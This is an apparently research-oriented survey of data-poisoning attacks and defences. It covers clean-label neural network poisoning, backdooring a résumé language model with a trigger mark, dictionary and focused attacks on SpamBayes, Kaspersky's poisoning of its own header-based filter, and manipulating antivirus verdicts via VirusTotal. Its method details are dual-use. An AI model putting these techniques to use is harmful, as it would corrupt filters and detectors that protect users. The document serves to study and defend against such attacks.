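Sometimes neither the truth nor a known habit settles the label. The attacker can then train a model on similar labelled data and treat its answers as predictions. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, ran an experiment that bears on how well this might work. Their victim has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and spreads the labels from the first group to the second. The similarity between examples i and j is

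S_ij = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²),

which is close to 1 for near-identical examples and close to 0 for distant ones. The number γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Each unlabelled example gets the average label of all the other examples, weighted by similarity.

The attacker flips a few of the known labels to make as many of the spread labels as possible come out wrong. To choose which ones to flip, the attacker can estimate the true labels of the unlabelled examples by running the victim's own method on the honest labels. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker who did this with one who had the true labels. In two classification tasks, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 and sorting news articles, both attackers chose exactly the same flips, except when they could flip only one label in the news task. In two tasks that involved predicting numerical values, the attacker with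 estimated labels did only slightly worse.

This is indirect evidence for label prediction, because the attacker still flipped training labels and used the estimates only to choose which ones. The attacker also had the victim's data and method. Matching the victim's settings mattered less. For example, in one of the number tasks, the victim's error under attack fell only from 0.223 to 0.218 when the attacker used an eighth of the correct γ. An attacker can't rerun a human labeller's judgement like a formula, so predictions of a person's labels are likely to be less exact.

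### Correct labels on misleading examples

Predicting the label is useful only if a correctly labelled example can do harm. Newsome and colleagues use the word "delusive" for an attacker who supplies such examples. One version of Polygraph looks for byte strings that appear in every worm sample collected so far, and blocks any traffic that contains all of them. Their attack on it works as follows:

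1. The worm's author adds 400 meaningless strings to every copy of the worm.
2. Polygraph collects some copies, correctly labels them as worms and includes all 400 strings in its signature.
3. The author leaves one string out of new copies, which no longer match the signature and get through.
4. Polygraph catches one of the new copies and updates its signature to require only the remaining 399 strings. The author then leaves out another string.

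Polygraph misses every new copy until it has collected 400 samples, although it has labelled all of them correctly.

Newsome and colleagues modelled the damage with a million vulnerable computers and a system that monitors 1,000 internet addresses. For every sample the system collects, the worm infects about one in 1,000 of the vulnerable computers it hasn't yet reached. The extra strings raise the number of samples the system needs from five to 400, so the worm infects 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 33%, of the computers before the system stops it, instead of about 0.5%. The model assumes that the system distributes each new signature instantly, so a real outbreak could be worse.

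They also tested a simpler version using a real exploit against a web server. Each copy of the worm contained a random selection of the 400 strings. When each string had a 99.5% chance of appearing, Polygraph still missed about 70% of worms after 100 samples. A newer system, Hamsa, missed only 5%. It stops adding strings once the signature rarely matches innocent traffic, so it includes fewer meaningless ones.

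### Clean-label attacks on neural networks

Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to mistake a particular photograph of a fish for a dog. An attacker who controls labels could add that photograph to the training set with the label "dog" for the model to memorise, but an honest labeller would call it a fish. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* describes how to get a similar effect from a picture that an honest labeller would call a dog.

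The method uses a network's features, the list of numbers f(x) that it computes from an image x just before its final decision. The attacker starts with the target t, which is the fish, and an ordinary picture b of a dog. The poisoned picture is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first part is small when the poisoned picture has nearly the same features as the fish, and the second is small when it looks like the original dog. Both can be small at once because a feature depends on many pixels. Suppose a feature adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Changing every pixel by two brightness levels out of 255, in the right direction, shifts this feature by 20,000, but a person would hardly notice the change.

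The labeller calls the poisoned picture a dog. To fit that label, training moves the boundary between the classes so that the picture falls on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too because its features are almost the same. The attacker uses β to balance the chance of getting the dog label against the chance of misclassifying the fish. A higher β keeps the picture closer to the original dog, which raises q, but leaves its features further from those of the fish.

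The researchers tested this on a public network, InceptionV3, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 1,801 pictures, one of them poisoned. In each of 1,099 trials, they chose a different target, and the model misclassified it every time. Its accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attacker did not know the training data but did know the network's weights, which is plausible because many developers build on the same public networks.

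The researchers warn that a perfect success rate isn't possible in general. The retrained layer had 2,048 weights, more than there were training pictures, so the model could fit every label, including the poisoned picture's. When they retrained all the layers of a smaller network, a single poisoned picture failed. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned picture's features back among those of its labelled class and left the boundary where it was. The researchers then used about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and reached success rates of up to 60%.

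Later work found that such attacks are less dependable than early results suggested. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested existing attacks under common conditions and found them highly sensitive to the set-up. According to Goldblum and colleagues, many became less effective when the victim's network or training procedure differed from the original experiment's. *MetaPoison* (2020) had more success against networks trained from scratch. Its attack could work for every pairing of classes in CIFAR-10, but the test used a reduced dataset and a poison budget of 10%, which is a lot for an outsider to supply.

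Making the attack stronger can make the label less certain. Goldblum and colleagues point out that many supposedly clean-label pictures are visibly corrupted, and a labeller who notices the damage may throw the picture out. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) reports that attacks limited to changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel seldom succeeded, so the study used a limit of 16 to give the defences a serious test.

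The victim's training method can defeat an attack even when the attacker predicts the labels correctly. In adversarial training, the model learns from copies of each picture with small changes chosen to confuse it. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, report that earlier clean-label attacks fail against this method if the attacker does not know about it. An attacker who does know can design the poisoned pictures using a model trained the same way. But to change the model's answer on an unaltered target, the attacker must alter the poisoned pictures more than the training method alters its copies, which makes the changes easier to see.

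### What control of the labels is worth

A résumé experiment in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of attacker more directly. The researchers studied groups of people who coordinate changes to their own data to influence a platform. They don't regard these groups as adversaries, since freelancers may have good reasons to push back against an algorithm that ranks them, but the technique is the same as planting a backdoor.

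The experiment used a language model trained on 25,000 freelancers' résumés to predict which of ten IT skills each person had. A group of freelancers inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words of their résumés to try to make the model assign a chosen skill to any résumé containing this mark. In one version, members could also change their label to the chosen skill. In the other, they couldn't change their labels, and only those already labeled with the chosen skill inserted the mark, so they had to know their own label.

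| Chosen skill | Share of résumés with it | Marked résumés needed, text and labels changed | Marked résumés needed, only text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | fewer than 125 | about 275 |
| Web developer | 23% | fewer than 125 | about 575 |
| Software developer | 50% | fewer than 125 | about 1,250 |

Without label control, the group needed to mark about 10% of the résumés in the chosen class, at least two to ten times as many as with label control. This was enough to make the model include the skill among its predictions, but not to make the model reliably rank it first.

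Changing only the text is difficult partly because a database administrator's résumé already contains text that predicts the label "database administrator", so the model learns little from the mark. If the group marks a web developer's résumé and also changes its label, the mark becomes the best predictor of the new label. Hardt and colleagues tested a related idea by randomising some of the training labels, which makes the rest of the text a less reliable predictor. Even a small share of random labels greatly improved the text-only group's control of the top prediction. Careless labelling can therefore help an attacker who has no control over labels, although it also makes individual labels harder to predict.

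The comparison changes if other people already use the mark. Suppose 100 honest résumés contain it and none has the chosen skill. A classifier that picks the most common label among marked résumés will pick the skill only if the group adds at least 101 marked résumés with that label, so a group that can change labels needs 101 members. If members are a random sample of freelancers and keep their own labels, only 11% can help with the database skill, so the group needs about 920. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), the other members help by keeping the mark out of their own data, so that within the group it always appears with the chosen label.

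### Where prediction fails

Ambiguous content is the most obvious problem for the attacker, but its effect depends on how many people label each item. Suppose 80% of people would call an injected email spam. A single labeller gives the expected label with probability 0.8, while a majority of five independent labellers gives it with probability 0.94. Using several labellers therefore makes the label easier for an outsider to predict, even though it makes it harder for malicious workers to change. If only 60% of people would call the email spam, a majority of five gives that label with probability 0.68, which is too low for an attacker who loses three times as much from a wrong label as they gain from the right one.

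Labellers may also consider how their labels will affect the filter. Newsome and colleagues discuss spam that contains words from job-offer letters, which could teach a filter to block real offers. They suggest that a savvy user might hesitate to mark such a message as spam for that reason.

An injected point has no effect if the victim never selects it for labelling. Suppose each point costs c to make and the victim selects it with probability s. The point is then worth injecting only if

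q > (L + c/s) / (G + L).

If L is three times G and c is a twentieth of G, an attacker whose points always get a label needs q above about 0.76. If the victim selects only one point in ten for labeling, q must exceed 0.875, and at one in twenty, even an attacker who always predicts correctly only breaks even. Points that take little effort to make, such as emails, can still be worth injecting when the odds of selection are low, but a carefully designed malware sample may not be.

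Delays can make a correct prediction useless, such as when a competing bid arrives before the filter's next weekly retraining. In the worm attack, by contrast, delays help the attacker. If the attacker drops a string before Polygraph has published a signature that includes it, the string is wasted. Dropping it late does the attack almost no harm, and the worm keeps spreading while the defenders prepare and distribute each new signature.

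The victim may also discard an example after labelling it. Koh and colleagues tested defences that remove the most unusual 5% of examples in each class before training, and none of the existing attacks they tried evaded these defences. They point out that a clean-label example can fool a human expert and still be a statistical outlier. For example, the features of the poisoned dog picture lie among those of the fish and are probably far from those of other dogs. Koh and colleagues' own attacks avoid detection partly by placing injected points close together, so that each has near neighbours. But those attacks also set the labels, and an expert might have chosen different ones.

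## What happens when a learning spam filter trains on hostile emails?

A spam filter that trains on hostile emails can start blocking ordinary mail, even if every hostile email has the right label. In their 2008 study of SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues added 101 emails to a training set of 10,000, and the filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. All 101 had the label "spam", which a careful recipient would also have chosen. The attack works because SpamBayes keeps a separate score for every word, and a few emails can completely change a rare word's score.

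### How SpamBayes scores an email

SpamBayes records which words each training email contains, ignoring their order and how often they occur. It also treats web addresses and pieces of the header as words. Suppose the training set has N_S spam and N_H ham emails, of which N_S(w) and N_H(w) contain the word w. The raw score of w is

P(w) = s / (s + h), where s = N_S(w) / N_S and h = N_H(w) / N_H.

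This is the score from the six-email example. On its own, it would make a word that has appeared in a single spam email look like certain proof of spam. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral 0.5, and pulls harder when it has seen the word less often. With the default settings, the smoothed score is

f(w) = (0.5 + N(w)·P(w)) / (1 + N(w)),

where N(w) is the number of training emails that contain w. A word seen in one spam email and no ham gets 0.75, and a word seen in ten gets 0.95.

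To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the n chosen scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent pieces of evidence:

S = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w)), H = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w))), I = (1 + S − H) / 2.

Here χ²(t) is the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom is at most t. S is close to 1 when the words point to spam, and H is close to 1 when they point to ham. The message counts as ham if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

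For example, suppose the filter scores a legitimate email on ten words, each with a score of 0.05. The email's overall score is almost 0. If an attacker raises the scores of four of those words to 0.90, the overall score rises to 0.25 and the filter marks the email "unsure". If the attacker raises eight, the overall score rises to 0.92 and the email goes to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues count "unsure" as nearly as bad as "spam" for a legitimate email, because the user has to look for the message either way.

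### Why rare words move furthest

An attacker could add 101 emails to a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, where all 101 contain the same two words and are labeled "spam".

| Word | Raw score before | Raw score after |
|---|---|---|
| In 10 ham emails and no spam | 0 | 0.91 |
| In 1,000 ham emails and 50 spam | 0.05 | 0.13 |

After the attack, 2% of spam contains the rare word, compared with 0.2% of ham, so the word looks like a strong sign of spam. The common word now occurs in 3% of spam but still in 20% of ham. The attacker would need more than 2,000 attack emails to push its score above 0.6, where it would start to count against a message.

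A rare word is easy to corrupt but is unlikely to appear in the next legitimate email, so the attacker includes many rare words at once. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the email's effect on the other words, so Nelson and colleagues conclude that the best attack email contains every word the victim might receive.

### When only some of the labels are "spam"

So far every attack email has received the label the attacker wanted. The next table shows what happens to two rare words when the 101 labels are mixed. One word had appeared in ten ham emails and no spam, and the other in ten spam emails and no ham.

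| Attack emails labelled spam | Attack emails labelled ham | Score of the ham word | Score of the spam word |
|---|---|---|---|
| none sent | none sent | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 91 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 51 | 50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 91 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

These are raw scores, but smoothing changes the post-attack scores by less than 0.01. If labellers call the attack emails spam nine times out of ten, the attack weakens only slightly. The ham word counts as evidence of spam as long as at least 67 of the 101 emails, about two thirds, are labelled spam. Sending more emails doesn't fully make up for wrong labels. With 500 emails and one in ten labelled ham, the ham word's score would reach only 0.87.

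An even split leaves both words with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, where SpamBayes ignores them, so the filter loses evidence that used to protect legitimate mail and evidence that used to catch spam. That may suit an attacker who just wants the victim to give up on the filter. It is much less useful to a contractor who wants one competing bid to disappear, because a bid with no words left that count as evidence is more likely to be labeled "unsure" than spam.

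### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues call the indiscriminate version a dictionary attack, because each attack email contains an entire word list. They tested it on samples from a public collection of 92,189 emails, built from the mail of the energy company Enron with spam added. Blaine Nelson later repeated the experiments with more word lists in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). The table shows his results for 101 attack emails and a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam.

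| Words in each attack email | Ham misclassified as spam or unsure |
|---|---|
| every possible word (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent words in the same groups | 19% |
| 98,568 words in an English spelling dictionary | 18% |

The spelling dictionary is the longest real list but does the least damage. Only about 16,100 of its words occur in the email collection, compared with about 26,600 from the shorter Usenet list, which includes slang and common misspellings. The remaining gap, between 37% and 96%, presumably reflects words on no public list, such as names, project titles and header fields.

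Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that Paul Graham, whose work inspired SpamBayes, argued in 2002 that the words most typical of a person's legitimate mail are friends' names and terms used at work, which spammers have no way of finding out. Graham was discussing spam that gets past a filter, but the same ignorance limits a dictionary attack. Even with that limit, the attack makes the filter mishandle more than a third of a person's mail, and few people would keep a filter that does that.

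The attack has little effect on how well the filter catches spam. The spammer benefits indirectly, when the victim turns the filter off or has to search the spam folder for lost messages.

Poisoning 1% of the messages is a larger attack than it sounds, because the attack emails are very long. With 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the spelling-dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. Each dictionary email was therefore about 340 times as long as the average original email.

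Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each message as a defense. Nelson answers that the attacker can split the list across several emails. Fewer than 1% of the ham emails in the collection were longer than 5,000 words, so a filter could set its limit there without losing much. The 25,000-word list would then take five emails instead of one, and the attacker would need about 505 emails, or nearly 5% of the training set, to have the same effect. The limit would make the attack harder to carry out and easier to notice, but wouldn't prevent it.

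Mason also objected that the idea was old and nobody seemed to be using it. He had tested something very similar in 2004 with Henry Stern and Michael Shepherd. According to Graham-Cumming, they put common English words into the spam that a filter trained on. In two tests, the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. Mason hadn't seen spammers try it in the four years since.

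Nelson's dissertation reproduces four suspicious emails that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. They consist of long strings of words and advertise nothing. Three contain many rare words, such as "chemisorb" and "bladderwort". Nelson considers them strong evidence that some emails may be attacks, but says that far too few arrived to poison a large commercial filter. They could also have been failed attempts at ordinary spam.

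The 2004 test came with a proposed defence, in which the filter treats as neutral any word an attacker could easily guess. This should work against a dictionary attack, but the filter could then no longer use most ordinary English words as evidence.

### Blocking one expected email

An attacker who knows roughly what a particular email will contain can use a focused attack, sending spam that contains words the email is likely to use instead of a whole dictionary. For a competing bid, these words would include the names of rival companies, products and employees. The attack emails can be of normal length, so a limit on length doesn't help.

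Nelson and colleagues tested this with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen ham emails as targets. The simulated attacker guessed each word of a target correctly with a fixed probability, and the attack emails used the headers of real spam. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) With 100 attack emails, guessing half the words changed the classification 32% of the time.

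The attacker can succeed with so many words missing because wrong guesses barely weaken the attack. Each attack email adds to the total number of spam emails, which slightly lowers the scores of words it leaves out. In the earlier example, 101 attack emails without the common word would lower its score from 0.048 to 0.047, but would raise the score of a rare word they contain from 0 to 0.91.

The later experiments in Nelson's dissertation gave stronger results. With an inbox of 10,000 emails and half of the words known, 101 attack emails changed the verdict on more than 90% of targets. Nelson had changed the method so that the attacker knew exactly half of each target's words, rather than half on average, and all the targets had more than 100 words. Short emails are probably harder to block because the header makes up more of the evidence, and the attacker can't imitate the rival's header.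 The bids a contractor would want to block are likely to be long.

### Emails that pass for ham

Nelson also dropped the assumption that victims always label attack emails as spam. A "pseudospam" email has the header of a spammer's usual messages, but its body comes from a newspaper article, a book or somebody's legitimate mail. It sells nothing, so some recipients won't bother to mark it as spam. The filter may then learn it as ham and gradually associate its header fields with legitimate mail. When the spammer later sends real advertisements with similar headers, the filter lets them through.

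Before the attack, SpamBayes failed to recognise about 10% of the spammer's messages. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, it missed more than 80% of them, counting "unsure" as a failure. The attack hardly affected how it classified other people's spam and ham, since those messages seldom shared the spammer's header fields.

Nelson concedes that this attack is less plausible than the other two, and so also tests what happens if recipients do mark the pseudospam as spam. The filter then missed more ordinary spam, up to nearly 15% of it, with little effect on ordinary ham. A failed attack therefore helps spammers in general, but it probably hurts the attacker, because the filter now treats the attacker's header fields as signs of spam.

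The damage from wrongly guessed labels probably comes from dilution, the same effect that slightly lowers the scores of words left out of a focused attack. Graham-Cumming had tried an attack that relied on dilution alone, sending a filter spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, such as "HLAHEJGE", under a real spam header. The filter recognised the headers, labelled the messages as spam and trained on those labels. As the total number of spam emails grew, each real spam word occurred in a smaller share of them. This had only a tiny effect. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam emails delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising ham.

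### Rejecting emails that do damage

The main defence that Nelson and colleagues propose is called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It measures what each new email would do to the filter before letting the filter learn from it. The version in Nelson's dissertation works as follows:

1. Draw a small training set and a separate quiz set from mail that the defender already trusts, 100 messages each.
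2. Train one filter on the small training set, and another on the same set plus the new email.
3. Compare how many quiz messages each filter gets right, and average the difference over three pairs of sets.
4. Do the same for 50 ordinary emails, to find out how much change is normal.
5. Reject the new email if it does much more harm than usual, with the limit set at three standard deviations below the median.

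The small training set matters because one email visibly affects a filter trained on only 100 others. In the original test, which used 20 training messages and 50 quiz messages, adding any dictionary email to the training set reduced the number of ham messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam email.

The next table shows results for training sets of about 1,000 messages, of which 1%, or about ten, were attack emails. The first four rows give the share of all ham that SpamBayes classified correctly, and the focused-attack rows give the share of targeted emails it classified correctly.

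| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, spelling dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary attack, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused attack, 30% of words known | 30% | 36% |
| Focused attack, 50% of words known | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused attack, all words known | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary email. It did badly against the focused attack because those emails target a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the quiz set may contain nothing like it. Even when the attacker knew the whole target, RONI caught only a quarter of the attack emails. On a malware detector, Suciu and colleagues found that an attacker can also design points whose measured harm stays below RONI's limit. When they tried a version of RONI that takes the attacker's target into account, it caught more of these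 points but still missed most of those with a small impact.

The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It wrongly rejected about 3% of normal mail, though this raised the share of spam the filter caught from 80% to 87%. Testing each email also requires training several filters. Nelson warns that RONI may reject correctly labelled examples of a new type of spam because they look unlike the old spam, which would slow the filter's adaptation to it.

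The other defence in the 2008 study leaves the training data alone and adjusts the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam together, so ham may still score lower than spam even when both score too high. The defender trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half and looks for cut-offs that separate the two classes. For each possible cut-off t, the defender calculates

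g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t).

The lower and upper thresholds are set where g is 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.10 and 0.90. With these thresholds, the filter sent no ham to the spam folder at any strength of attack, and marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also marked almost all of the spam as "unsure", even when only 1% of the training emails were poisoned. A user would still have to sort through that spam by hand, so the attacker would achieve much the same result.

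### Giving the attack a category of its own

RONI needs trusted mail to start from, which a defender may not have if the attack emails were already present when the filter was first trained. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, propose a method for this case. They work with naive Bayes, a close relative of SpamBayes that models each class by how often each word occurs in it. An ordinary naive Bayes filter has one set of word frequencies for all spam, so attack emails distort it directly. Miller and colleagues allow spam to have two:

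P(email | spam) = β₁·P₁(email) + β₂·P₂(email),

where β₁ and β₂ are the shares of spam that belong to each component. The first component starts with the word frequencies of everything labelled spam, and the second with those of ham. The computation then alternates between two steps, much as in the Dawid–Skene model. It estimates how likely each spam-labelled email is to belong to each component, and then recalculates the word frequencies from those estimates. Attack emails full of legitimate words collect in the second component. If the emails in one component mostly look like ham, the defender discards that component. A statistical criterion decides whether the data justify two components at all, so the defence should stay out of the way when there is no attack.

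They tested it with about 16,000 training emails and up to 100,000 attack emails. Each attack email was as long as a real spam message, and its words were drawn at random according to how often they appear in ham. When the filter was retrained on a poisoned batch, the defence kept accuracy at around 90% however many attack emails there were. When the attack was present from the start, the defence did about as well as the ordinary filter against weak attacks and far better against strong ones.

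The undefended filter's accuracy didn't fall rapidly until there were more than 20,000 attack emails, which is more than the entire original training set, whereas 101 emails can ruin the other filter. The two filters work differently, but email length probably explains much of the gap, since 101 emails with 90,000 words each contain about as much text as 32,000 ordinary ones. An attacker who has to write emails of normal length, and wants to disrupt a victim's mail in general, may need to send tens of thousands.

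Miller and colleagues acknowledge that natural changes in spam could complicate the method, because a new type of spam might also need its own component. They leave open how to handle an attacker who poisons both classes at once. Their attack emails imitated ham in general, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a few dozen emails about one company's bid.

### Kaspersky attacks its own filter

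The best evidence that similar attacks could work on a commercial system comes from the security company Kaspersky. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an experiment on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that picks out suspicious emails and holds them back while the company updates its other filters. The network uses only an email's technical headers, not its text. Its inputs include the order of the headers, the name of the sender's mail program and the message's identification code. Its training labels come from the verdicts of Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine.

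An attacker can easily predict the label of an injected email when an engine labels messages using their bodies but the neural network trains only on their headers. To get a rival's mail quarantined, the attacker copies the style of the rival's headers and fills the body with obvious advertising or known phishing links. The engine detects this content and labels the message as spam. The network then learns to associate headers like the rival's with spam, because its training data omits the body that explains the label.

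In the simplest version of the attack, the network tended strongly to quarantine the rival's mail once more than 5% of its training emails were poisoned. Kaspersky points out that if the network trained on 100 million messages, the attacker would have to send more than five million, which the company's monitoring would probably detect.

A more precise attack needed only 0.1%, or 100,000 messages on the same scale. Some mail programs write the time into the identification code, so the researchers dated the poisoned emails to the day Kaspersky would release the new model. The network learned to quarantine the rival's mail on that day. An outsider is unlikely to know the release date, so they also tried a date one year later. The tests before release then showed no sign of the attack, but the backdoor might not survive a year of retraining.

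The usual measures of quality barely changed in any of these experiments, partly because the rival's mail makes up a small part of the total. The test data also came from the same source as the training data and contained the same share of poisoned emails labelled as spam. If a network had learned to classify those emails as spam, as the attacker wanted, its answers would therefore count as correct.

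To detect the attacks, Kaspersky compared the old and new models' predictions on legitimate mail. With so much data, standard statistical tests found significant differences even between two clean models. The researchers instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to shift to match another, and compared it with the usual distances between clean models from different periods. This detected every attack except the delayed one, which had not yet changed any predictions.

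### What filters look at now

Word-counting filters are still in use. The manual that Debian (2025) distributes for SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, documents a Bayesian classifier, along with lists of common words for it to skip. Skipping common words does little to stop a dictionary attack, because the attack hardly changes the scores of those words anyway.

But the classifier is now usually one part of a larger system. Fastmail's *Spam filtering* explains that the email provider adds up points from SpamAssassin's rules, a frequently updated content filter and a Bayesian database. The database learns from messages with very high or very low total scores, and users can also train it by marking their mail. If an attack corrupts the word scores, the other checks still count towards the total. For this reason, Nelson expected the attack to affect SpamAssassin less, and perhaps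 not at all.

Some filters have also stopped scoring words one at a time. The Bayesian classifier in Rspamd, another open-source filter, uses combinations of words within a window of five, which gives it roughly five times as many features as there are words. An attack email with 25,000 words would therefore produce about 125,000 combinations, while the same words can form more than 600 million ordered pairs. If the email listed its words alphabetically, it would contain few of the phrases that people write. Using combinations would weaken a focused attack less, particularly if the rival's bids follow a template that the attacker can copy.

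The largest providers rely heavily on information that an attacker can't change by rewriting an email. Google lists the sender's internet address and domain, whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves, and what users have marked as spam. In 2023, Gmail also adopted a new way of representing text, designed to resist invisible characters, lookalike letters and keyword stuffing (Google, 2023). In 2024, it added a language model that, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, increased the amount of spam Gmail blocks by a fifth and checks a thousand times as many user-reported messages each day as Gmail did before. These checks could also make it harder to corrupt the filter with false reports, as spammers tried to do with "not spam" reports in 2017, though Google doesn't say how much weight it gives the model's output.

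There is much less evidence about how hostile training emails affect filters built on language models. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) still cites the SpamBayes result, alongside many attacks that only disguise spam from a filter that has already been trained. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) report that filters based on the older models GPT-2 and BERT are vulnerable to "data poisoning", but they use the term to mean that a filter trained on one collection of emails does worse on another. Nobody injected any hostile emails. A dictionary attack might fail against filters like theirs because the models read at most 32 tokens of each message, a tiny part of a 90,000-word email. An attacker would have to choose a few words carefully, as in a focused attack.

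Other systems use a language model alongside the older methods. Rspamd (2024) describes a plugin that sends a message to a GPT model only if the other checks haven't clearly identified it as ham or spam. The plugin's manual lists an option, off by default, that uses the model's verdicts as training labels for the Bayesian classifier. With this option on, an attacker would have to predict how the language model will classify an email, and could test emails on a similar model beforehand.

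## What changes when software assigns the labels?

When a program assigns the labels, an attacker can often give it an example and see the label before the victim trains on it, whereas a spammer has to guess what a recipient will do. The attacker can also look for examples that the program labels wrongly. In a 2026 experiment, altered files with false antivirus verdicts made malware detectors misclassify 92% of the programs the researchers had targeted.

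### Checking a label instead of guessing it

Malware detection is the main case in which software assigns the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) report in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that a detector may need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Nobody can examine that many by hand, so dataset builders rely on antivirus engines, which flag files that match known threats. VirusTotal runs each submitted file through about 70 engines and shares the files and verdicts with security companies. The builder then chooses how many engines must flag a file for it to count as malicious. Many builders use a threshold of about ten, while the threshold for EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, was 40.

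Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal and read the verdicts. If the file gets the label the attacker wants, the chance q that an injected point gets the expected label is close to 1. The attack is then worth trying even if a wrong label would seriously harm the attacker's aim. Submitting the file also places it where dataset builders may collect it, because VirusTotal keeps submitted files.

The attacker still can't be sure which label a file will get. They may not know the builder's threshold, and antivirus companies keep updating their engines, so a builder who scans the file again months later may get a different verdict.

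### Correct verdicts on marked files

Severi and colleagues considered it impossible for an attacker to control the engines' verdicts, so they designed a clean-label backdoor, an attack that needs only correct verdicts. The attacker gives many harmless programs the same unusual combination of properties, called a watermark, and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless. A detector trained on these files learns to treat the watermark as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker later adds it to malware to evade detection.

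A test of the watermark attack used EMBER, whose training set has 600,000 labelled files, each described by 2,351 numbers. The watermark fixed eight of those numbers. After training on 6,000 marked files, or 1% of the set, a detector built from decision trees recognised less than 3% of marked malware, although a detector trained without marked files had recognised all of it. The poisoned detector's accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

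Most of the 2,351 numbers are hard to set in a real program without breaking it, but the researchers built a tool that could change 17 of them. When they used only those 17 and could not see inside the detector, the same number of marked files left it recognising about 45% of marked malware.

### False alarms that spread

The antivirus industry already had evidence that outsiders could influence verdicts. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, explain that a day earlier someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns. Microsoft corrected the false alarms within eight hours, but they had already affected hundreds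 of thousands of customers.

Batchelder later told Reuters that in the printer case, someone had inserted bad code into a legitimate file, and Microsoft's systems had classified the result as malicious. The real printer software looked so similar that the antivirus program quarantined it too. Attacks on learning detectors work in much the same way. A false label on an altered copy affects how the detector classifies the original.

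Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. In August 2015, Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had spent more than ten years tricking rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files, partly to punish companies that copied its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign, and told Reuters that it had been the victim of a similar attack in November 2012. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. Boris Sharov, who ran its Russian competitor Dr.Web, doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other companies, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

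Kaspersky publicised one experiment in which VirusTotal received ten harmless files, along with Kaspersky's verdict that they were malicious. Reuters says that Kaspersky created the files, while KrebsOnSecurity credits a German computer magazine. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had followed Kaspersky in flagging them. Dr.Web ran a similar test with slightly modified clean files, which it never flagged itself. Seven products flagged them at first, and half of all the products did a week later.

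This copying weakens the case for pooling verdicts. If nine engines flag a file only because a tenth did, requiring ten flags is no stricter than requiring one. The problem may be smaller now, since security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict without checking it.

### Changing the verdict but not the features

Some research on malware detectors assumes that the attacker can change labels. In *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) flipped 10% and 20% of the training labels. An outsider would normally need access to the dataset to do this, but not if they can fool the engines that assign the labels.

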